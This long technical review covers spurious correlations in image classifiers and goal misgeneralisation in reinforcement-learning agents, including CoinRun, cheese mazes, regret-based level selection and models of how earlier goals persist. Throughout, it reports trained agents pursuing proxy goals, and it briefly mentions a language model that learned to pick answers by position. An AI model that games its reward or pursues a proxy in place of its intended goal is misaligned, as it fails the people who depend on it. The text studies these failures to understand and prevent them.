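Work on image classifiers also shows a gap between what a network represents and what it uses. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks trained to tell water birds from land birds, using images in which 95% of the birds appeared against a matching background. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst.

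When every training bird had a matching background, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When the test birds were shown on plain grey instead, the same network scored 94%, about as well as a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted.

If so, developers might only need to change how the network combines its features. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer trained on a small set of images in which the background did not predict the bird. For a network first trained on the usual 95% mixture, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photographs of celebrities, where sex partly predicted hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

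These networks had already learned from ImageNet, so their ability to recognise birds may have come mostly from pretraining. Another experiment avoids this problem because the researchers trained the networks from scratch. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and in training the two halves always indicated the same class. On test images where the halves disagreed, the networks classified by the top digit every time and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Yet when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, a linear classifier could still identify it from the network's activations with high accuracy.

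This failed for photographs of cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When the two halves of the training images always agreed, the network represented too little information about the vehicle for the classifier to recover. The classifier could recover it if just 1% of the training images broke the pattern. A simple feature can therefore keep a complex one from forming, but apparently only when the complex one is much harder to learn and the training data contain no exceptions.

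Later work found limits to what a new last layer can do. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, coloured patches appeared next to many harmless lesions but never next to cancerous ones. Among lesions without a patch, the new last layer raised accuracy on cancerous ones from 64% to 86% but lowered accuracy on harmless ones from 94% to 78%.

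Le and colleagues found some units that responded to the lesion and others that responded to the patch. A third group responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one. A new last layer can give such a unit more or less weight, but it can't separate the unit's two signals. This evidence comes from heat maps of selected images, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

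How often features share units probably depends on the task. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that separate sub-networks learned the intended feature and the misleading one. The units that learned the misleading feature kept representing it, and others eventually learned the intended one. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, by contrast, most units that represented the hard feature represented the easy one more strongly.

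The intended feature may be available in the activations, but the new last layer also needs examples that distinguish it from the misleading one. Earlier studies had found that retraining could help even with held-out data that seemed as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the gains came mainly from a better balance between groups in the held-out data, sometimes because the method gave extra weight to examples that the network had got wrong. When the balance was the same as in training, retraining brought no improvement. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that training squeezes the images of each class into nearly identical activations and that held-out images escape this.

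### From features to goals

These studies measured features of an input, such as the value of a bit or the kind of bird in a picture, rather than goals. A mouse's network would represent the mouse's position, the walls and the cheese, because planning a route requires all three. If the walls explained half of the variance in the network's activations, that would not show that the mouse was seeking walls.

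A fixed goal may not show up in this measure, because R² can only detect things that vary between inputs. The location of the cheese changes from grid to grid, but the goal "reach the cheese" may stay the same. If the weights encode that fixed goal, it explains no variance, even if it completely controls the mouse. If a network switches between goals depending on context, a signal for its current goal would vary, so R² could detect it. Even then, the signal could be as small as the single activation that often redirected Mini and colleagues' mouse.

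A dominant direction is therefore weak evidence of a dominant goal, and this also holds for directions found in fine-tuned language models. A stronger test would be to change the direction on a level that distinguishes the goals and check whether the mouse heads for a different place, then repeat this with weaker signals that the first analysis might have missed.

By analogy with the bird classifiers, a mouse that always runs to the corner may represent the cheese well but not use that representation to choose its moves. If so, further training might redirect it more easily than its behaviour suggests, provided that some of the new grids have the cheese away from the corner. But a classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a mouse chooses a long series of moves. The mouse's habits may be spread over many layers, so retraining only the last layer might not be enough to change them.

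## Do trained agents pursue the simple goal or the intended one?

Agents that learn from reward can learn to pursue the wrong goal, much as image classifiers can learn to identify a bird by the background of the photo. Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in 2021 and 2022, with networks that played simple video games from the pixels on the screen. A typical agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels generated by a program.

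### Coins, cheese and keys

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The other three tasks take place in mazes. In each task, Langosco and colleagues kept something constant in training and changed it in the test.

| Task | Reward | Training levels | Test levels | Behaviour in the test |
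|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, mostly ignoring the coin |
| Cheese maze | Reaching the cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Colour or shape | Reaching a yellow line | Yellow line anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
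| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agents remained competent in the test. The CoinRun agent, for example, still dodged obstacles on its way to the wrong place. In the keys-and-chests test, only half of the keys were useful, and collecting the rest delayed the reward. The agent sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which show the keys it is carrying.

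The colour-or-shape maze differs from the others because nothing in training determines whether "yellow" or "line" is the right goal. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. If the developers wanted the agent to go to lines, this is goal misgeneralisation.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model counterpart to CoinRun, in which option A is the right answer to every training question and the model learns to choose by position.

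Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents, placing the coin randomly in a larger share of levels for each successive agent. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000, made agents miss the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. Agents trained without any such levels still missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. However, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent beat a baseline by only 3.63%, and suggests that the agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

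Training does not have to include every position where the coin might later appear. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with different ranges of coin positions. When the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere in a level. In the cheese maze, however, the agent kept using location as a guide until Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within quite a large region around the corner.

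### Was the learned goal the simpler one?

Langosco and colleagues say that "move right" appears to be easier for the CoinRun agent to learn than "move to the coin". In an earlier blog post about the same experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the agents in CoinRun and the cheese maze learned the proxies because they were simple in terms of the agents' actions. The researchers did not measure how simple any goal was, so this explanation has to be checked task by task.

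CoinRun best fits the idea that training selects the simpler goal. To run right safely, an agent has to recognise monsters and obstacles. To collect the coin wherever it is, the agent also has to recognise the coin. "Move right" therefore has a shorter description, and it probably also needs a smaller circuit and less training. Because these three measures of simplicity agree, we can't tell from the result which of them matters.

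In the cheese maze, the corner-seeking agent also doesn't need a cheese detector. But it can't reach the corner by repeating one action, as the CoinRun agent nearly can reach its goal. Both the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker have to find a route through walls that change from level to level, so the proxy is a smaller part of the whole policy and simplifies it proportionally less.

"Yellow" and "line" are each a single feature, and neither is obviously shorter to specify. Colour is simpler only for this kind of input, where colours arrive already separated but the network has to combine several pixels to recognise a shape.

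Simplicity is a poor explanation of the goal the agent learned in keys and chests. The agent collected keys and also opened chests, so it had to recognise both. In their later version of the environment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues express the proxy as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. That takes longer to write down than a reward of 1 for each chest. The agent's behaviour may still be simpler than the intended behaviour, because an agent that collects every key never has to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned the proxy because it gave more frequent feedback. There were so many chests in training that nearly every key soon led to a reward.

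### A preference for one colour channel

The strongest challenge to the simplicity explanation concerns the colour-or-shape maze. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the network, which made the lines vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent can't choose an object that is missing from its input, so the 89% figure is weak evidence that it preferred colour to shape.

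Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. They began with 100 agents that learned to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determined both the initial weights and the training levels.

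Most of these agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, although several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. Others, trained identically except for the random seed, still preferred the gem.

The likely explanation is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one for red, one for green and one for blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green channels and none in the blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone.

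| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Detects only the gem, so goes to the gem | Detects both, and apparently goes by shape |
| Red | Detects both, and apparently goes by shape | Detects only the gem, so goes to the gem |

The same agent can therefore seem to pursue colour in one test and shape in the other. In the original mazes, the background textures were not evenly spread across the three colour channels, which may be why so many agents relied on green.

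To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. Offered a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers of these agents preferred each, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, an agent's preference between the two lines should predict its choice between the red line and the yellow gem. It did, but accounted for only 56% of the variation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, as if it had learned something about both colour and shape.

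Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain one of their results. A red line on a black background appears in only one channel, so agents that learned to reach it had no choice of channel, and the researchers expected no misgeneralisation. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents went for the line and half for the gem.

The study undermines the claim that the agents learned "yellow" because colour is simpler than shape. Many of them hadn't learned "yellow", which would require detecting high red, high green and low blue. But a detector for a single channel is simpler than one for yellow, and probably simpler than one for lines, so the result is compatible with a different kind of simplicity bias. Simplicity can't explain why agents with the same training relied on different channels, since red and green are equally simple. The networks that learned modular addition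 were similarly arbitrary in which of several equally simple circles they used.

Colour is not always the stronger cue, since the agents that Brown and Young trained in other mazes generalised more by shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their own mazes may not be varied enough to produce the preferences that more complex agents would have.

### How many distinguishing levels are enough?

Two per cent of levels with random coins went a long way in CoinRun, but developers may not know which proxy to guard against, and the levels that expose it may be much rarer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in three environments, each a 13 × 13 grid with a mouse in it:

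- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is normally in the top-left corner. In distinguishing levels, it can be anywhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese normally lies on a dish. In distinguishing levels, the two are apart, and reaching either one ends the run.
- In Keys and Chests, there are normally 3 keys and 10 chests. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the researchers also tried none and all. With ordinary random sampling, agents needed a share of around 10% to generalise correctly in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and around 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below these thresholds, they did well on normal levels but failed on distinguishing ones. They did not fail from incompetence, because they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

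These agents trained on many distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, training lasted 200 million steps and each run lasted at most 128, so there were at least 1.5 million runs. When 1% of the levels were distinguishing, the mouse met at least 15,000 of them and still misgeneralised. Nobody has measured the complexity of these policies, so we can't tell whether the mouse favoured the corner for longer than the free energy formula would predict.

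More training helped only a little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training in Cheese on a Dish. With a share of 1 in 1,000, random sampling gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the methods described below did after 200 million.

### Training on levels where the agent does badly

Random sampling rewards a policy for its average performance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the regret on the worst possible selection of levels instead:

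π* = argmin_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

Here an adversary chooses Λ, a distribution over levels, to maximize G, which is again the regret, the policy's shortfall from the highest achievable reward. Suppose one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, and a corner-seeking mouse loses a reward of 1 on each of these. Its average regret is only 0.001, but its worst-case regret is 1, because the adversary can choose a distribution that contains only distinguishing levels.

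Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the highest achievable reward on any distribution of the same levels. Because the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore falls at most ε short of the optimal reward on each level, and so on average over any distribution of them. This guarantee doesn't depend on which goals are simple, but it applies only if training finds such a policy.

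In practice, the adversary is a program that keeps a store of levels on which the current agent has high estimated regret, and trains the agent on them. It regularly samples new levels and adds those with higher regret than the ones in the store. Suppose it samples 100,000 levels, of which 100 are distinguishing. With random sampling, these would make up 0.1% of training. But a competent corner-seeker has almost no regret on the other levels, so a store of the 200 levels with the highest regret should include all 100 distinguishing ones. This raises their share to half without anyone having to identify the proxy. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese on these levels, its regret there falls and other levels replace them.

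A more advanced method, ACCEL, also edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. This can turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones.

When distinguishing levels made up 1% of the levels in Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly, while random sampling did not. The best results came from ACCEL when the researchers gave it the exact highest achievable reward for each level. This version was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

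Whether the adversary selects levels for high regret or just for low reward affects what the agent learns. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had it choose the levels where the agent earned the least, the cheese was walled off in about 80% of its stored levels for most settings of Cheese in the Corner. The agents then failed to learn even the normal levels. A level that nobody can solve has zero regret, so selecting for high regret does not favor it.

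### Where the method fails

Developers usually don't know the highest achievable reward, so in practice they can estimate regret as the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level minus what it earns there now. In Keys and Chests, an agent that always collects too many keys may never earn the higher reward that was possible. Its best past result is then no better than its current one, so the estimated regret is close to zero on the levels where its real regret is high. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

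The adversary also has to encounter distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not move the cheese out of the corner, so when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL couldn't create any and the agents misgeneralised. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, ACCEL succeeded even without distinguishing levels in the training distribution. But someone first had to make the cheese's position editable. Even with some distinguishing levels in training, a few agents still handled certain cheese positions badly.

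The reward must also be correct on distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If so, selecting for high regret could repeatedly train the agent on incorrect rewards. However, reward information on these levels may not always be necessary. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* describes an agent that kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information there, and generalised correctly.

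A further experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues helps to separate different kinds of simplicity. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the network the cheese's position in one channel and the dish's position in six identical channels, to favour the proxy. When the cheese and dish had one channel each, all the methods, including random sampling, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra dish channels made random sampling much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

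Showing the dish in six channels can make the proxy goal "reach the dish" faster to learn, and achievable with smaller weights, without making it shorter to describe. Suppose that part of a network adds up the six copies, each multiplied by a weight. Gradient descent then strengthens the total response six times as fast as it would with one copy. Spreading the same response evenly over six weights also cuts the sum of their squares to a sixth. This suggests that, in this task at least, learning speed or weight size matters more than description length, though the experiment doesn't separate the effects of speed and weight size.

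### What behaviour can show about an internal goal

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading right or heading for the wall by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which is strong evidence against "go to the wall" as a description of its behaviour.

The training algorithm uses two of the network's outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward and helps train the actor. The two share most of their early layers. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent was just to the left of the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. So the actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being next to the wall. A behavioural test would reveal only the first of these, and it's unclear whether either counts as the network's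 goal.

The formal test of whether a path comes from an "agent" or a "device" has a similar weakness. Langosco and colleagues tried it on a 20 × 20 grid, using paths they had generated themselves. When the path led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. When the path consisted of random moves until it happened to meet a memorised route, the probability was 0.067. But the devices could respond only to the type of square in front of them. The test would probably classify a network with a richer set of habits as an agent, even if the network represented no outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues also did not define how low the reward has to be for a failure to count as goal misgeneralisation.

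Behaviour can still rule goals out. If a mouse can detect and reach the cheese but repeatedly goes to the corner instead, the goal "reach the cheese" does not determine its moves. Researchers have to check that the agent can detect both options, as the vanishing red lines show.

A good result is harder to interpret. A mouse that finds the cheese wherever it is might be pursuing cheese, or any object that isn't a wall. Telling these goals apart would require a level with another object in it, and Cheese in the Corner has no such levels. The minimax regret guarantee has the same limit, since it covers only the levels that the adversary can choose.

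Results from one agent may not apply to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They warn that an explanation of a trained network's behaviour may not hold after retraining with a different random seed.

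## Does further training replace a simple goal?

Researchers usually test for goal misgeneralisation once, at the end of training. A mouse that failed such a test might have become a cheese-seeker if training had continued. Two studies from 2026 looked at how policies change during training. Elliott and colleagues found that more complex policies replaced simple ones in a grid where the cheese was often away from the corner. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then another, and found that the agents still valued features of the first.

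### From drifting to seeking cheese

Elliott and colleagues at the research organisation Timaeus and the University of Oxford removed the inner walls from the 13-by-13 cheese grid, leaving 121 open squares. The mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese, and a run lasts at most 64 moves. Because the mouse and the cheese can start in only 14,520 arrangements, the researchers could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

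They varied two settings. The first, α, is the share of levels in which the cheese is equally likely to be on any square. In all other levels it is in the top-left corner. The second is the discount factor γ, which lowers the reward for slower routes, so that a mouse that reaches the cheese on move T earns γ^(T−1). Shortening a route from 20 moves to 10 raises the reward from 0.56 to 0.76 when γ is 0.97, but only from 0.83 to 0.91 when γ is 0.99.

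When α is 0, the mouse learns to go to the corner wherever the cheese is, as in earlier experiments. When α is 1, nothing makes the corner special and the mouse never favours it. For values in between, the policy tends to stay much the same for a long time and then change quickly. With α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, the policy usually went through three phases. The table gives the local learning coefficient (LLC) in each phase, averaged over 25 runs.

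| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | Heads for the top-left corner, by way of the cheese where possible | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The drifting policy doesn't depend on what the mouse observes. It still gets the mouse to the corner, because a move into a wall leaves the mouse where it is, but those moves are wasted. From a square five to the right of the corner and five below it, the trip takes about 12.5 moves on average instead of 10.

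In the corner phase, the mouse stops wasting moves and starts to use the position of the cheese. If the cheese is straight above it, the mouse keeps going up, and if the cheese is directly to its left, the mouse keeps going left. But it never goes down or right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse can reach it in only 29% of arrangements. With α at 0.6, a mouse that followed this policy exactly would get the cheese 57.5% of the time. A few training runs had a further phase, in which the mouse could find the cheese in one half of the grid but not in the other.

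The first two policies may not involve goals. Moving up or left at random is a habit, and the corner policy could be either a goal or a small set of habits. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training replaces simple policies than that it replaces simple goals.

### Rising complexity at each step

At each change of phase, the regret quickly fell and the LLC quickly rose. The LLC estimates varied a lot between runs in the later phases, but the averages for the three phases are far apart. Of the 25 runs, 23 went through all three phases, but Elliott and colleagues had picked these values of α and γ because they gave the largest proportion of runs with two transitions. Other settings give a less tidy sequence.

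Although the LLC rises whenever the regret falls, it does not seem to be just regret measured on a different scale. If it were, the average LLC and average regret of the three phases would lie on a straight line. Across the 23 runs they did not, and a deviation this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.0001).

Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where corner-seeking and cheese-seeking both have zero regret. This estimate often spiked or suddenly changed slope when the mouse switched from one policy to the other. In principle, then, measurements on ambiguous levels could reveal that a network has changed its policy, even though its score on them stays the same. But the estimates were much noisier than those made on the full mixture of levels, and the researchers already knew when to look for a change.

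### How long the simple policy lasts

To study the timing, Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents at each of 12 combinations of α and γ. The mouse always started drifting early in training. The number of weight updates it took to get from drifting to the corner phase closely followed a simple formula:

updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

With α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, this gives about 990 updates. Lowering γ to 0.97 would reduce that by about 250, because a direct route then earns noticeably more than a wandering one. The other parameter, α, controls how often the cheese is scattered. Elliott and colleagues argue that scattering it more often should increase the incentive to stop drifting, but in their fit it delays the corner phase, possibly because fewer levels then reward a quick trip to the corner.

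Some mice went straight from drifting to seeking cheese, without ever becoming corner-seekers. This happened to the mice trained with γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, and to some of those trained with γ at 0.98 and α at 0.7. In these settings, a direct route to the corner earns little more than drifting there, while a mouse that can find cheese anywhere earns much more. So not every agent has to learn the simple proxy first. Whether one does depends partly on how much more reward the proxy earns than the agent's previous behavior.

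These results support the qualitative prediction of the free energy formula, but a rough calculation suggests that it predicts the timing of the changes poorly. Moving from the corner policy to the cheese policy raises the LLC by about 203 and lowers the regret by about 0.37, so the formula favors the cheese policy above a critical sample size of about 4,600 runs. A single weight update in this experiment uses 9,600 runs, which already exceeds that size. Yet in the training run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million runs. Even if the estimated difference in regret were ten times too large, the critical size would be only about 60,000 runs.

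The numbers would agree if each unit of regret counted for far less, but the theory gives no independent reason to choose that scale. Elliott and colleagues do not claim to predict the timing.

The training rule offers a simpler explanation for the delay. Under REINFORCE, a run that ends without cheese gets no reward, so it doesn't change the weights. When a corner-seeking mouse fails to reach cheese below it, the failure doesn't make it less likely to head for the corner next time. It can improve only through the occasional run in which it happens to move down or right and finds the cheese, and these runs become rarer as it gets better at heading for the corner. Many training algorithms compare the reward with an expected value, so a run with a lower reward than expected does change the weights. Elliott and colleagues left this comparison out, which may have made the simple policies last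 longer.

### The same policy in a simpler form

In every run, the LLC gradually fell during the cheese phase. The mouse's behaviour and its regret hardly changed, so the network seems to have switched to a simpler way of implementing the policy. Training on the same levels can therefore keep simplifying a network after the reward has stopped improving noticeably.

The fall in LLC resembles the late stage of grokking, in which, under weight decay, a circuit with smaller weights replaces the earlier one. Here, though, the size of the weights rose steadily throughout training, from about 70 to 77. By that measure the network became slightly more complex while its LLC fell, so a general shrinking of the weights cannot explain the fall. Elliott and colleagues attribute it to gradient descent settling into a simpler representation, but they did not examine the network's circuits to see what had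 changed.

For the same reason, it's unclear what happened to the mechanism behind the corner policy. In Elliott and colleagues' view, a change of phase can replace the underlying algorithm, whereas the usual view is that later policies refine and extend earlier ones. They measured a change in the complexity of the whole network, which could happen under either view. A network that learns to seek cheese might still contain a corner-seeking circuit that rarely affects its moves. The maze-solving mouse that Mini and colleagues studied was drawn to both the cheese and the corner, depending on the maze.

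### Training on one object and then another

Brown and Young asked what remains of a goal after an agent is trained on a different one. Their agents saw 8-by-8 mazes as colour images and learned to reach a single object. The object was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, coloured black, red or blue. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and each move that didn't reach it earned −0.1.

The researchers first trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which was either red or black. Blue would have added little, since red and blue each use one colour channel. This produced 12 single-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in total. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

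Brown and Young tested agents on 276 pairs of objects, including some objects in a new colour, green, and some in two new shapes. A single score per object predicted 89.7% of the preferences that were not used to fit the scores. That figure excludes near-ties and is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

An agent's preference for a feature was measured as its average score for all the objects with that feature. Some features influenced the agents much more than others, and shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross shape had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

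Brown and Young call this difference salience. Description length doesn't explain it, since "any cross" and "any diamond" are equally short. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents in other mazes prefer whatever they can read from a single colour channel. The results here don't fit that pattern, because a red object is also visible in one channel, yet shape usually influenced the agents more.

Agents trained in two stages kept values from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. To test this more generally, the researchers compared pairs of agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first object. Agents valued a feature much more if it had been part of their first goal, even when it was absent from the second. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also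 pursued more of the test objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' old values also affected what they learned from the second goal. An agent that had learned to reach a red object that wasn't a cross, and then trained on a red cross, ended up valuing red more than before. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably. If the goals shared no feature, the order made little difference.

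The learning curves suggest why. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. But some agents had no drop, because the new object had a feature they already pursued. Such an agent reaches the new object from the start, so it can learn little about the new shape from the reward. This is much like gradient starvation, except that the stronger feature became dominant in an earlier stage of training.

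### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young built a small model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. It describes each agent with only ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. The model then simulates how training changes these numbers. In the simplest version, the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

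P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The model raises this probability by gradient ascent, as real training does, but with a bonus of strength τ for remaining somewhat unpredictable. The gradient is proportional to 1 − τv, where v is the value of the goal object, so v stops rising at 1/τ. Brown and Young estimated from the data that τ is about 0.7, which corresponds to an agent that reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

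The full rule for one stage of training is

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

Here w is the list of ten numbers. φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature. S is a matrix that describes how salient each feature is and how much training on one feature affects another. The fraction measures how far the object's current value is from 1/τ. All the lists w that give the object a value of 1/τ form a flat surface, and training moves w straight to the nearest point on it, which is called a projection.

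Now suppose that all features are equally salient and that every value starts at zero. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a red ring. In units of 1/τ, its values are:

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After the red ring alone, for comparison | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first stage, the red cross gains a value of 1, split equally between its colour and its shape. The red ring starts the second stage with a value of 0.5 because it is red. Red and the ring shape split the remaining 0.5, so each gains 0.25. The cross shape stays at 0.5 because no cross appears in the second stage.

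The old shape therefore has a higher value than the new one, 0.5 compared with 0.25. The old object does too, since a red cross has a value of 1.25 and a red ring has a value of 1. If a maze contained both and the agent reached one of them, the model with the estimated τ predicts that it would be the cross about 59% of the time, even though the agent's most recent training was entirely on the ring.

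The same numbers reproduce all three effects in the data. Red ends up stronger than after one stage (0.75 instead of 0.5), ring weaker (0.25 instead of 0.5), and the value of the cross persists. If the first object were a blue diamond and the second a red cross, all four features would finish at 0.5 in either order, which matches the finding that order matters mainly when goals share a feature.

Real features differ in salience, but this does not reverse the result. With the saliences that Brown and Young estimated from their data, and values still starting at zero, the rule gives 0.65 for red, 0.55 for cross and 0.35 for ring if the cross comes first. If the ring comes first, it finishes at about 0.51 and the cross at 0.33, even though the cross is more salient. So in this model, coming first can outweigh being easier to learn. But this advantage can fade. In the equal-salience example,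 if training kept alternating between the two objects, red would approach 0.67 and each shape 0.33, whichever came first.

### How well the model fits

With its 57 adjustable settings fitted to all 298 agents together, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, again leaving out near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3%. This is good evidence that an agent's earlier training helps determine what it pursues.

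The evidence that order matters is weaker. A version of the model that treated the two stages as simultaneous reached 87.1%, almost as high as the full model. In cross-validation, which tests a model on agents left out of the fit, the full model had an average error of 0.153 and the simultaneous version 0.155, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The full model had a clearer lead, with an error of 0.185 against 0.202, when the researchers fitted both versions only to single-stage agents and then predicted the two-stage ones. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not fully describe these effects.

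They also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that changing only the random seed could reverse an agent's preference, so the individual cases above could be partly accidental. The averages over many sequences are more reliable, because the same features appear in many combinations. But all the agents used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. The model also assumes an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This is reasonable for coloured shapes, but may not be for a goal such as honesty, which is harder to divide into parts.

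### What it costs to keep an old goal

Keeping the early policy reduced the agent's reward during further training in one study but not in the other, which may explain why the two appear to disagree about whether further training removes what an agent learned first. With α at 0.6, a mouse that kept to the corner policy missed the cheese in 42.5% of runs. An agent that still valued crosses while learning to reach a red ring lost no reward, because its mazes contained no crosses until the researchers brought them back for the test.

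The latent policy gradients model shows this difference because it also covers mazes with an unrewarded object. Suppose the agent in the worked example starts its second stage in a maze that contains an unrewarded red cross as well as the rewarded red ring. At first it mostly goes to the cross. The first update then raises the value of "ring" the most, lowers the value of "cross" by about four fifths as much, and barely changes the value of "red", which both objects share. The old preference now reduces the agent's reward, so training starts to remove it.

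This prediction has some support. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained without unrewarded objects, it predicted the preferences of agents trained with such objects about as well as it fitted the whole data set. However, this tests the model's overall accuracy, and they do not separately report what happens when the unrewarded object is the agent's former goal.

In the grid study, the early policies had lower LLCs than the later ones, which may be why the network found them first. In the maze study, Brown and Young chose which goal the agent learned first, and it was no simpler than the second. Its features survived because the agent had learned them first and nothing in the second stage penalized them. A complex goal learned early could presumably survive in the same way, so the persistence of an early goal is weak evidence that training prefers simple ones.

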